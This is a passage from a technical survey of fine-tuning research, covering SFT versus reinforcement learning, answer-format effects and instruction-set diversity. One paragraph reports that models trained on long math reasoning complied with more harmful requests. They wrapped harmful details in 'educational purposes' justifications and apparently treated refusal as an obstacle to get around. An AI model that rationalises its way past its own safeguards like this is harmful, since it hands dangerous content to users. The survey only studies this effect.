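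Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, using 640 small updates in both cases. Repeating the examples gave better results even outside mathematics, with 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond against 46.8% for the single pass. If SFT mainly caused memorisation, repetition should have made the results worse. However, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, after 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

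#### The effect of the solutions

Eight passes helped only with suitable data. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on four sets of about 20,000 examples:

| Training data | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Math, long reasoning and solution | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| Math, the same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
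| Math, short human-written solutions | 74.8 | 38.4 | 20.4 |
| Countdown, long reasoning and solution | 91.5 | 53.0 | 43.8 |

The human-written solutions to the same math problems often skipped steps, and training on them made the model worse in all three subjects. Ren and colleagues attribute this to their low quality. Style may also have contributed, since solutions by Qwen3-32B are probably closer to what another Qwen3 model would write.

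Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, is almost the same as the card game in which Chu and colleagues saw memorization. Yet training on Countdown examples with long reasoning improved the model's scores in competition mathematics, science and programming. The examples contain hardly any facts about these subjects, so the model probably carried over the procedure of trying an approach, checking it and going back.

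#### Weaker models copy the length

The same math data helped weaker models less. The performance of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also dipped and then recovered, but they gained less than the 14-billion-parameter model. The model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even on mathematics. Its responses stayed long, which suggests that it had copied the form of long reasoning without learning to use it.

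Factors other than size also mattered. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model than Qwen3-14B, gained 20 points on GPQA-Diamond after training on the math data but less than one point on MATH-500 after training on Countdown. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough mathematical knowledge before a general search procedure helps much.

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning on the same problems for 640 updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. But in SFT the model trained on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, while in reinforcement learning it trained only on its own attempts. They don't treat this result as evidence that SFT is better in general.

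### Matching the amount of data

Reinforcement learning usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often trains on one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains the difference in generalisation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and measured its average score on twelve tests from other areas, such as science, planning and common sense.

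Their reinforcement learning run used eight attempts per problem. For SFT, they began with one correct response per problem, written either by Qwen3-14B or by the model they had just trained with reinforcement learning. They then enlarged the SFT data in two steps. They first matched the number of correct attempts in the reinforcement learning run, which took 39,623 examples. Then they added 98,641 incorrect attempts to match the total, for about 138,000 examples. The results were:

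| Training | Examples | Average on twelve tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Eight attempts per problem | 43.8 |
| SFT, responses by Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, responses by the reinforcement-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% reinforcement-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | About 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, responses by Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, responses by the reinforcement-trained model | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
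| SFT, 90% reinforcement-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

With the full 138,000 examples, SFT caught up. Its lead of 0.6 points in the last row is no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. The incorrect attempts did no apparent harm, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' success with wrong solutions.

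The successful SFT runs got all or most of their data from the model trained with reinforcement learning. They show that SFT can pass on the gains from reinforcement learning, but not that a developer could have skipped it. With the same number of responses from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT remained 7.1 points behind. The gap was smaller for a newer base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where reinforcement learning scored 42.5, SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 39.7, and SFT on an equal mixture scored 42.6.

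More data also meant more computation, so Hou and colleagues tried training on the 39,623 correct responses three times. This took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set but gave a lower score. That seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repeating examples works better than using fresh ones. One possible reason is that Hou and colleagues' full set already contained eight responses to each problem, so the model saw each problem eight times in a single pass.

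Hou and colleagues think that the extra responses help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in the responses, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction. The data covered 101 methods with one response per problem and 132 with eight. A model trained without the rare methods used them 455 times on MMLU-Pro instead of 550. The number of uses that led to a correct answer fell much further, from 108 to 40, so something besides the choice of method must have changed.

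They also give a mathematical argument for why a method's rarity matters more in SFT. Suppose a question has *K* correct methods. The SFT loss pushes the model towards each method in proportion to its share of the training data, so a rare method gets little reinforcement. Reinforcement learning gives every correct answer the same reward. For a one-layer model after a single update and for large *K*, they prove that SFT handles new questions that require a particular method if that method makes up at least 1/log *K* of the training answers. If its share is below 1/*K*, the model succeeds at most half the time. With *K* = 100, these thresholds would be about 22% and 1%. Real networks and training are far more complicated, so the proof illustrates a possible cause but doesn't establish it.

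### Low scores on MMLU-Pro

Some of the gap that Hou and colleagues set out to explain may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, one of their twelve tests, guessing scores about 10%, but the model trained on 15,607 responses from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, so most of its responses must have contained no answer that the scoring program recognized.

The answer format used in training may explain this. Hou and colleagues prompted the model to put its final answer in a box during reinforcement learning, a common convention in mathematics, and their SFT responses presumably used the same format. The usual scoring script for MMLU-Pro searches for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, so a model that always boxes its answer would score close to zero even if its answers were correct. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that the same response can yield different answers, or none, depending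 on the extraction rule.

The averages look quite different without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+:

| Training, with about 15,000 examples for SFT | Twelve tests | Ten tests, without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, responses by Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, responses by the reinforcement-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |

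On the ten remaining tests, the mixture nearly matched reinforcement learning with about a ninth of the matched data. The larger data sets may have helped mainly by restoring a recognizable answer format. The average score for SFT on the reinforcement-trained model's responses rose by 5.0 points from the small set to the large one, and raising only the two MMLU-Pro scores to the level of reinforcement learning would have added 3.7 points to the average.

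Format may also have inflated the gains from reinforcement learning. About 9 of the 10 points gained came from four tests: MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Pro+, BIG-Bench Hard and ACPBench. On the other eight, the average rose only from 42.6 to 44.3. The base model scored only 9.2 on MMLU-Pro and 10.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, so it too may often have failed to give a recognizable answer.

Still, answer format does not fully excuse the SFT models' failures. The reinforcement-trained model had also practiced putting its answers in a box, yet it scored 45.7 on MMLU-Pro. If the SFT models kept using the box, they failed in the same way as the Sokoban models that kept writing "Up" and "Down". Their reasoning may have been sound, but they didn't adapt to a new instruction.

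### Objective, data and length of training

The SFT objective alone does not explain the failures. Changing the data while keeping the same loss let models learn to use new names for moves, improve at science after training on mathematics, and match a model trained with reinforcement learning.

The effect of longer training also depends on the data. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, success under new instructions rose briefly and then collapsed as training went on, while in Ren and colleagues' experiments it collapsed first and then recovered. A one-word answer to a fixed prompt is easy to learn, and further training mostly strengthens the model's tendency to ignore the prompt. A chain of thought with thousands of tokens takes much longer to learn, and a model whose training stops halfway has learned only its length.

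The objective does matter when the data are narrow. SFT pushes a model towards the given answers even if they are far from anything it would write, so it tends to change the model more than reinforcement learning does. Lin and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, while keeping the fixed Sokoban prompts and one-word answers. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of the renamed puzzles, up from none, but its success with the original names fell from 92% to 77%. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from staying close to the starting model.

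Reinforcement learning also selects its own data. In GRPO, the version that Lin, Ren and Hou and their colleagues used, attempt *i* at a problem receives the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for the attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem has no effect on training. GRPO thus concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Hou and colleagues cite *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) for the view that this filtering explains part of RL's advantage over SFT. That paper studies models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data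 to narrow the gap.

All these experiments use puzzles, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, which are only part of what people ask a model to do. Ren and colleagues' IFEval scores show that better reasoning doesn't reliably make a model better at following instructions:

| Base model | Before training | Math with long reasoning | Math without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
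| Qwen3-8B | 54.8 | 56.6 | 63.7 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 51.1 | 46.9 | 52.6 |

Long reasoning raised GPQA-Diamond scores by 9 to 21 points in these models but changed IFEval scores by −4 to +5. Training on the solutions without the reasoning led to higher IFEval scores in all three cases. Another model, Granite-4.1-8B, gained about 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and lost 13 on IFEval.

Developers also want instruction-tuned models to refuse harmful requests, but after training on mathematics with long reasoning, all three models in the table complied with substantially more of 300 such requests. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning raised compliance much less. Qwen3-14B's responses often began with a warning, justified the request with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. Ren and colleagues found such justifications in 67.3% of its responses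 after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. They counted set phrases, which are more common in longer texts, so these percentages probably exaggerate the difference. They suspect the model had learned to treat a refusal as one more obstacle to work around, which would be a case of SFT generalizing beyond its training data.

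## How the range of instructions limits generalisation

In the Sokoban experiments, a model learned to follow new names for the moves once the names in its training prompts varied. This result doesn't show how much variety an instruction set needs, or which kind. To find out, researchers keep the number of training examples fixed and vary how many instructions they cover.

### Coverage and three kinds of diversity

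An instruction set has good coverage if it contains examples of most of the kinds of tasks and instructions that the model will receive in use. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another. A large set of very different chess problems is diverse, but it has poor coverage for a general assistant. Many researchers treat the two as the same. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), for example, adopts a definition of diversity as the "self-similarity" or "coverage" of the data.

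Researchers also use "diversity" for three different things. Suppose an instruction set contains only "Summarize this article in one sentence". A developer can add:

- more instructions, such as "List the people this article mentions", which call for different responses
- more wordings, such as "Give the gist of this article in a single sentence", which calls for the same response
- more kinds of meaning, such as requests to translate a menu, fix a program or plan a trip

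FLAN's ten templates per data set mostly added wordings, while its clusters added kinds of meaning.

Collecting more text adds variety only slowly. *FineInstructions* used 4.3 million distinct templates to generate about 1.08 billion instructions, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them. But the number of templates grew roughly with the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so ten times as many documents gave only about 1.7 times as many templates.

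Kinds of meaning are hard to count. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, placed two million instructions on a two-dimensional map where similar ones lie close together. They divided the map into a grid of 500 × 500 cells and measured a set's coverage by the number of cells it occupies. They then trained Llama3-8B on 36 sets of 20,000 examples and fitted

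$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log D + \beta_2 \log S$$

Here *L* is the loss on test examples, *S* is the coverage and *D* is the depth, a measure of how much the model learns from the examples compared with others in the same part of the map. Coverage and depth explained over 70% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, and the loss was lower when either was higher. But the test examples were a random fifth of the same two million, so a set that covers more of the map also resembles the test more closely. The result shows the value of covering the instructions a model will be given, but it is little evidence about instructions outside that range.

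*Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) describes a similar comparison, also with sets of 20,000 examples, and suggests that coverage may matter more than depth at this size. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025), which compares sets of 10,000, variety in the words of the responses tracked performance more closely than variety in the instructions did. A broader set of instructions usually brings more varied responses too, so some of the benefit researchers credit to the instructions may come from the responses.

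### Rewriting strings

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models from scratch on an artificial task to study variety without the influence of pretraining. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who wrote the survey.) Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model must replace only the first match. The rule iss → art turns "mississippi" into "martissippi" and leaves "canada", which has no match, unchanged.

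The models used the GPT-2 architecture but had only six layers and, judging by their dimensions, about five million parameters. They started with random weights and a vocabulary of 26 letters and a few markers. Every training set had a million examples, but Zhang and colleagues varied the number of rules those examples were divided among. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules.

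Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. This is likely because a model can memorize what to do for each of 300 rules, but with thousands it is easier to learn the general procedure of reading the rule, finding the match and replacing it.

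In another version, between 10% and 50% of the examples had no match, so the right answer was to copy the input. Models trained on few rules copied every input, a surface pattern that gives the right answer whenever there is no match. Models trained on about 400 rules or more handled inputs both with and without a match.

These papers count each rule as a separate instruction, but all the rules describe the same task. A new rule is closer to a new number in "write at most 20 sentences" than to a new type of task such as translation. The experiment therefore shows how many examples of a changing detail a model needs before it responds to that detail, and is weaker evidence of how many tasks an instruction set needs.

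### Uneven frequencies and narrow patterns

In real instruction sets, some tasks are far more common than others. Zhang, Wang and Charton imitated this by making a few rules very frequent and most rare. This made little difference to accuracy on new rules when there were 10,000 or more rules, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the frequencies became too uneven.

*From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) suggests that rules with less than 0.1% of the examples hardly count, so a model trained on 1,000 rules with unevenly distributed examples effectively trains on fewer than 500. That threshold can't hold in general, because in a training set of a million examples it would require 1,000 examples per rule, and models trained on 100,000 rules did well with an average of ten each. The less frequent rules may contribute little because the few frequent ones dominate the loss,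 or because the rarest hardly appear at all.

They also restricted the letters in the rules to one of three patterns: repeated letters, as in "aaabbbccc", repeated groups, as in "abcabc", or mirrored groups, as in "abccbaabc". Models trained on one pattern could apply new rules of the same kind, but their accuracy was zero on rules with fewer repetitions or no pattern. Training on repeated letters and repeated groups together didn't help. Models trained on all three patterns reached high accuracy on less restricted rules with 5,000 training rules, but failed with 500.

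This is good evidence that a large number of instructions doesn't make up for a narrow range. It is weaker evidence that a model needs three kinds rather than two, since the papers report only one of the three possible pairs. The benefit might have come from adding mirrored groups in particular, rather than from having a third kind.

The texts to which the model applied the rules mattered as well. The next experiment varied how often the string to replace occurred in each training text. The test texts contained it between 1 and 20 times, and the table shows the accuracy on new rules:

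| Occurrences in each training text | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Training on 1,000 rules with texts that varied in the number of occurrences gave better results than training on 2,000 rules with that number fixed, whatever its value. Varied inputs can therefore reduce the number of instructions a model needs.

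### The same tests on pretrained models

A pretrained model can usually replace strings already, so Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a harder task. It had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word by shifting each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. If the rule is to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by one, "The cat slept" becomes "The eph slept". They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 40,000 examples, 40% of which required no change.

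When trained on few rules, Llama learned only to copy sentences that needed no change, but with more rules it learned to replace and encrypt new words. Halving a training set with 9,000 rules did harm only when the examples were removed unevenly.

The algebra experiment, in *Only-IF* (2024), comes closer to a task that needs understanding. Mistral-7B received an expression and a general rule, such as

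$$a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$$

The model had to find the part of the expression that fits the rule and rewrite it, leaving the rest alone. In (2*x* + 5)² − (3*y* − 6)², for example, *a* is 2*x* + 5 and *b* is 3*y* − 6. The model did poorly on this task before training, even with worked examples in the prompt.

Every training set had 50,000 examples, so sets that covered more rules had fewer examples of each. The model became better at applying rules it had never seen as the number of rules in training increased. Variety therefore also helps a pretrained model, at least on tasks it can't already do. Zhang and colleagues don't report a sudden change like the one at 400 rules in the string experiment.

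### From eight tasks to 1,836

Real tasks vary much more than replacement rules do. In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google combined most of the existing public collections into a set of 1,836 tasks called Flan 2022. According to *Large Language Models*, tuning the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on it improved results by 9.4% on average. The set also contained chains of thought, so this figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the number of tasks.

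In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks. They trained T5 models of five sizes on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full set. Every selection included the same eight tasks, which were used to test the models on tasks they had trained on. Scores on these eight peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked at a higher number of tasks and declined less. The scores probably fell because each of the eight tasks made up a smaller share of the training.

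On MMLU, which was not part of the training, scores kept rising as the number of training tasks grew to the full set, in all but the smallest model. The rise was logarithmic, so going from 800 tasks to 1,600 would help about as much as going from 8 to 16. *OPT-IML* (2022) found that increasing the number of tasks from 16 to 1,024 did not change performance on familiar tasks.

Adding examples of each task helps much less than adding tasks. In *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), performance on new tasks stopped improving at 64 examples per task. A T5 model with 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks, which scored 48.4.

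*ZeroPrompt* (2022) includes a direct comparison on unseen tasks. The last two columns use the same total of 102,400 training examples:

| Model size | 100 tasks, 128 examples each | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples each | 800 tasks, 128 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

Ten times as many tasks added 4.8 points for the smallest model but only 0.7 for the largest. Larger models may need fewer tasks because they learned more in pretraining. The tests may also have been too easy to separate models that score close to 90.

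#### Tasks that add little

The number of tasks can overstate their variety, because some collections contain many similar ones. About 1,556 of the tasks in Flan 2022 came from Super-NaturalInstructions. When Longpre and colleagues removed that collection from an evenly weighted mixture, the MMLU score fell by only 0.5 points. Removing a much smaller group, the P3 tasks that FLAN lacked, lowered it by 2.6 points. Differences this small could partly be chance, but they fit the string models' failure to learn from many rules of one pattern. Longpre and colleagues also warn that performance may level off if too many tasks come from one source.

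Developers can also create new kinds of task from existing examples. Longpre and colleagues reversed some of the training examples, so that the model received an answer and had to write the question. Without these reversed examples, a 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 41.7 on MMLU instead of 50.3, while its score on familiar tasks stayed at 73.8.

### Variety in current training sets

Recent studies mostly compare sources of training problems for agents or reinforcement learning, and few vary ordinary instructions. In these studies, broader training data generally helps, but the size of the benefit varies.

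In *WorkBorne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 7,882 tasks for agents that work in the command line from 1,061 collections of real files. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on successful attempts by a stronger model. For the same amount of training, using more collections consistently worked better than creating more tasks from each one.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) shows that adding variants of the same work can bring little improvement. The number of task variants for each of 50 scientific workflows was increased from six to ten, which raised the total from 300 tasks to 500. With 1,000 training examples in both cases, the score on a test of command-line work rose by only 0.75 percentage points.

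*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on 20,000 programming problems of one type with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems of each of four types. The four types included working out a program's output and finding an input that produces a given output. Qwen3-8B did better on mathematics, which neither set included, when trained on four types than when trained on one.

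*Forge* (2026) reports that a model trained on ten optimization tasks did better than one trained on three, even though each of the ten had less than a third as much data. But the scores on other kinds of test were 53.6 and 53.0, too close to support the paper's conclusion that variety matters more than quantity.

A robotics experiment shows most clearly that the kind of variety matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), robots practiced with one object in up to 16 scenes. Their success rate in new scenes rose by 31 percentage points with one training method and 36.5 with the other. With new objects, they did worse than before the training, although performance recovered with one of the methods as the number of scenes grew.

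### Specializing and diversifying

Someone who wants a model for a single purpose, such as programming, has to decide whether to spend part of the training data on anything else. Zhang, Wang and Charton began with 20,000 programming examples and replaced some of them with general instructions from Alpaca. The scores are averages over two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and stricter versions of both:

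| Alpaca examples among the 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best when a tenth of the examples were unrelated to programming. But almost all of DeepSeek-Coder's gain came from HumanEval and its stricter version, which use the same 164 problems. Its HumanEval score rose from 62.2% to 68.3%, which means it solved ten more problems, while its MBPP score fell slightly.

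In a larger experiment with 75,000 examples, DeepSeek-Coder scored 66.4 after training on programming alone, 68.1 when 1,000 of the examples came from Alpaca, and 67.2 when 15,000 did. So the useful amount of general data was one or two thousand examples in both experiments, about as many as in LIMA's training set, and did not grow with the amount of programming data.

Zhang, Wang and Charton emphasize that a model trained on the best mixture of 20,000 examples beat one trained on 75,000 programming examples. The difference is only 0.7 points, and they updated all the model's weights in the larger runs but apparently used LoRA in the smaller ones.

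The algebra task showed a similar trade-off. Mistral was trained on a few chosen rules and tested on more complicated expressions that called for the same rules. Replacing some of the training examples with examples of other rules improved the results, but replacing too many made them worse. The replacements helped more when they covered a wider selection of rules.

#### General assistants

For general assistants, they trained Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a set of problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and replaced part of it with broader data. OpenOrca contains FLAN instructions with explanations written by a GPT model. The last column is the average over all tests except IFEval:

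| Training data | IFEval | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 Alpaca | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract, 20,000 OpenOrca | 42.3 | 51.2 |
| 70,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 40.8 | 51.9 |

Using four times as much UltraInteract data improved scores on the other tests but not on IFEval, which measures how exactly a model follows instructions. Broader data raised IFEval scores by 11 to 19 points. The broader data also helped on the other tests with 20,000 examples, but that advantage nearly disappeared with 80,000. Most of the benefit of a broad mixture was therefore in following instructions exactly.

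This doesn't prove that variety itself was responsible, because Alpaca and OpenOrca are both more varied than UltraInteract and more similar to IFEval's prompts. A narrow set of examples close to the test might have done as well, as 6,000 targeted question-answer pairs did for LLaMA on Natural Questions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing a broad set with an equally large narrow set that resembles the test just as much.

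#### What a specialist loses

Training a model on more examples of the same tasks can make it better at those tasks but worse at others. *PhysFieldBench* (2026), which tests whether models that process images understand physical fields, doubled the training data for 18 tasks from 2,250 to 4,500 examples. Normalized accuracy rose from 52.6 to 58.2 on those tasks but fell from 25.8 to 16.2 on tasks outside the training set.

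O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models for four companies' tasks. After about two passes through the data, the models stopped improving at these tasks, while their general ability to follow instructions declined. Adding new examples of the same task didn't make more passes worthwhile. Muon, an alternative to the usual method of updating the weights, preserved more of the general ability, so the narrow data were not the only cause of the decline.

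### Basic compliance and exact obedience

The string experiments seem to conflict with the finding that models trained only on poems still wrote recipes or biographies when asked. Those models had seen only one kind of instruction so, judging by the string experiments, they should have answered every request with a poem.

The main difference is pretraining. The string models started with random weights, so they could learn to apply rules only from the examples in their training data. Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B had already learned in pretraining which responses suit which instructions, so training on poems only had to get them to respond. Narrow training data could still override what a model had learned in pretraining, as in the model that answered almost everything with a chess game.

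The two experiments also use different standards of success. A judge can prefer a biography that is too long or partly wrong, so that experiment measures basic compliance, or whether the model recognizably does what the user asked. The string task measures exact obedience to a rule the model has not seen before, and one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong.

A pretrained model doesn't need diverse instructions to learn basic compliance, but the encryption and algebra experiments and Mistral's IFEval scores suggest that diversity helps it follow instructions exactly. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained models to satisfy checkable constraints, attaching several constraints to each prompt also improved performance on unseen constraints. Using up to five or six per prompt worked better than using up to three, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two. Adding IFEval's own constraints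 to their 29 new training constraints helped mainly on IFEval and less on IFBench, so extra training constraints don't help equally with all unseen ones.

Following an instruction exactly can also mean setting aside a familiar task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) points out that most research on instruction tuning tests whether models can do new tasks, and rarely tests whether they can override a familiar one when told to. A model that has answered thousands of multiple-choice questions may still pick the right option when the prompt asks for a wrong one. More multiple-choice questions on other subjects would do little to correct this, but training on prompts that sometimes change what counts as the answer might.

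Variety may work partly by protecting an ability that a pretrained model already has, such as the one the Sokoban models lost during training with fixed names. The string models did not have such an ability to begin with.

For this reason, the threshold of 300 to 1,000 rules does not indicate how large a real instruction set must be. After reinforcement learning on only five types of constraint, Tülu 3 improved on several others. Zhang, Wang and Charton acknowledge in their first paper that their artificial task may leave out the effects of knowledge from pretraining. The failures they found are more informative than the threshold, because similar ones appear in pretrained models. Llama did worse when the examples were unevenly distributed, and the Sokoban models failed when the training prompts were too narrow.

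## How instruction sets are built and where each method fails

Zhang and colleagues' survey complains that instruction sets are limited in size, diversity and creativity. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had made the same complaint in nearly the same words, when most instructions still came from academic data sets. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied the effect of "Okay" on Olmo 3.) Developers now have five main ways to build an instruction set, and size is no longer the obstacle:

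| Method | Who writes the instructions | Who writes the responses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting academic data | Researchers, as templates | Earlier labelers | Flan 2022, 1,836 tasks |
| Recruiting writers | Staff, experts or volunteers | The same people | Dolly, 15,000 pairs |
| Generating with a model | A language model | A language model | Self-Instruct, 82,439 examples |
| Collecting conversations | Users of a chatbot | The chatbot | WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, 241,307 prompts |
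| Using documents | Internet users, turned into templates | The documents' authors, mostly | FineInstructions, about 1.08 billion pairs |

### Converting academic data sets

Converting existing datasets into instructions takes little work because people have already labeled the data. But researchers chose the tasks for research, and many are classification tasks, which users rarely ask for.

Wang and colleagues measured this mismatch by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 50,000 examples from the academic dataset Super-NaturalInstructions and, separately, on examples that GPT-3 had generated. On other tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the model trained on the academic data had the higher ROUGE-L score, 49.5 against 39.9. On 252 new instructions about practical matters such as email, social media and programming, graders who did not know which model had written each answer rated the model trained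 on generated data much higher. But this second test somewhat favored the generated data, because the same research group had written both the test instructions and the examples that GPT-3 started from.

Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar pattern while developing Olmo 3. They trained OLMo 2 on a base set of 100,000 examples and then added one source at a time. FLAN's converted tasks raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 29.5 to 35.0, but left the AlpacaEval score at 5.8. Conversations from WildChat raised AlpacaEval to 19.2 but BIG-Bench Hard only to 30.7. The final training set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, still includes 89,981 FLAN examples.

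### Recruiting writers

People can also write instructions and responses from scratch. The software company Databricks released one such set, Dolly, which has 15,000 pairs according to *IKS-Instruct* (Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues, 2026). Expert workers wrote the 9,500 examples in No Robots, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant.

These sets are small because writing takes time. If a writer needs 15 minutes per example and earns $20 an hour, a set of 15,000 examples would cost $75,000. GPT-3 generated the Self-Instruct data for about 0.7 cents per example, or roughly $110 for 15,000.

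Paying writers does not guarantee variety either. A writer has to think of a new task and be able to solve it, and Wang and colleagues observe that people tend to come up with familiar tasks. Volunteers cost less, but they contribute as much or as little as they like, so a few enthusiasts can write much of the set. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used only 7,132 of the 88,838 OpenAssistant prompts they considered. Those prompts and No Robots together made up 1.8% of their instruction set.

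### Generating instructions with a model

Self-Instruct needs only a few human-written examples. Wang and colleagues used the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, and proceeded as follows:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example.
2. Software drew eight instructions at random, six from the seeds and two from the model's earlier output, and put them in a numbered list. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.
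3. GPT-3 decided whether each new instruction was a classification task, after seeing 31 labeled instructions.
4. For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote an input (if the task needed one) and then the response. For classification, it wrote the possible labels first and then an input for each label. Otherwise it tended to produce inputs with the same label, such as only correct sentences for a task about finding grammar errors.
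5. Software kept an instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. It also removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, duplicates, identical inputs with different responses, and responses that repeated the input.
6. The remaining instructions joined the pool, and the process started again.

This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600. One of the researchers then checked a random sample of 200:

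| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the response correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Is everything valid? | 54% |

With 200 examples, the 54% has a margin of error of about seven points. The checker may also have been lenient. One example listed as valid describes tying shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end, which would not tie the shoe.

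In one of the flawed examples, several people at an interview answer questions with numbers, and the task is to find the person with the highest salary. The input gives five numbers for each of six people, from 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for the first to 27, 28, 29, 30, 31 for the last. Nothing connects the numbers to salaries, and the response is "Highest salary".

Training on this example makes the words "Highest salary" more probable after a question that has no answer. A good response would point out that the numbers don't show anyone's salary, but this example trains the model to repeat a phrase from the question and accept a faulty request. One such example hardly matters among 82,439, but the model could pick up a habit that many flawed examples share.

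Despite these errors, the data worked well for its time. Tuning on it raised GPT-3's score on Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9, just below the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Before tuning, GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should. Examples with wrong answers can still correct those faults. Similarly, T5 learned almost as much from wrong examples in the right format as from correct ones.

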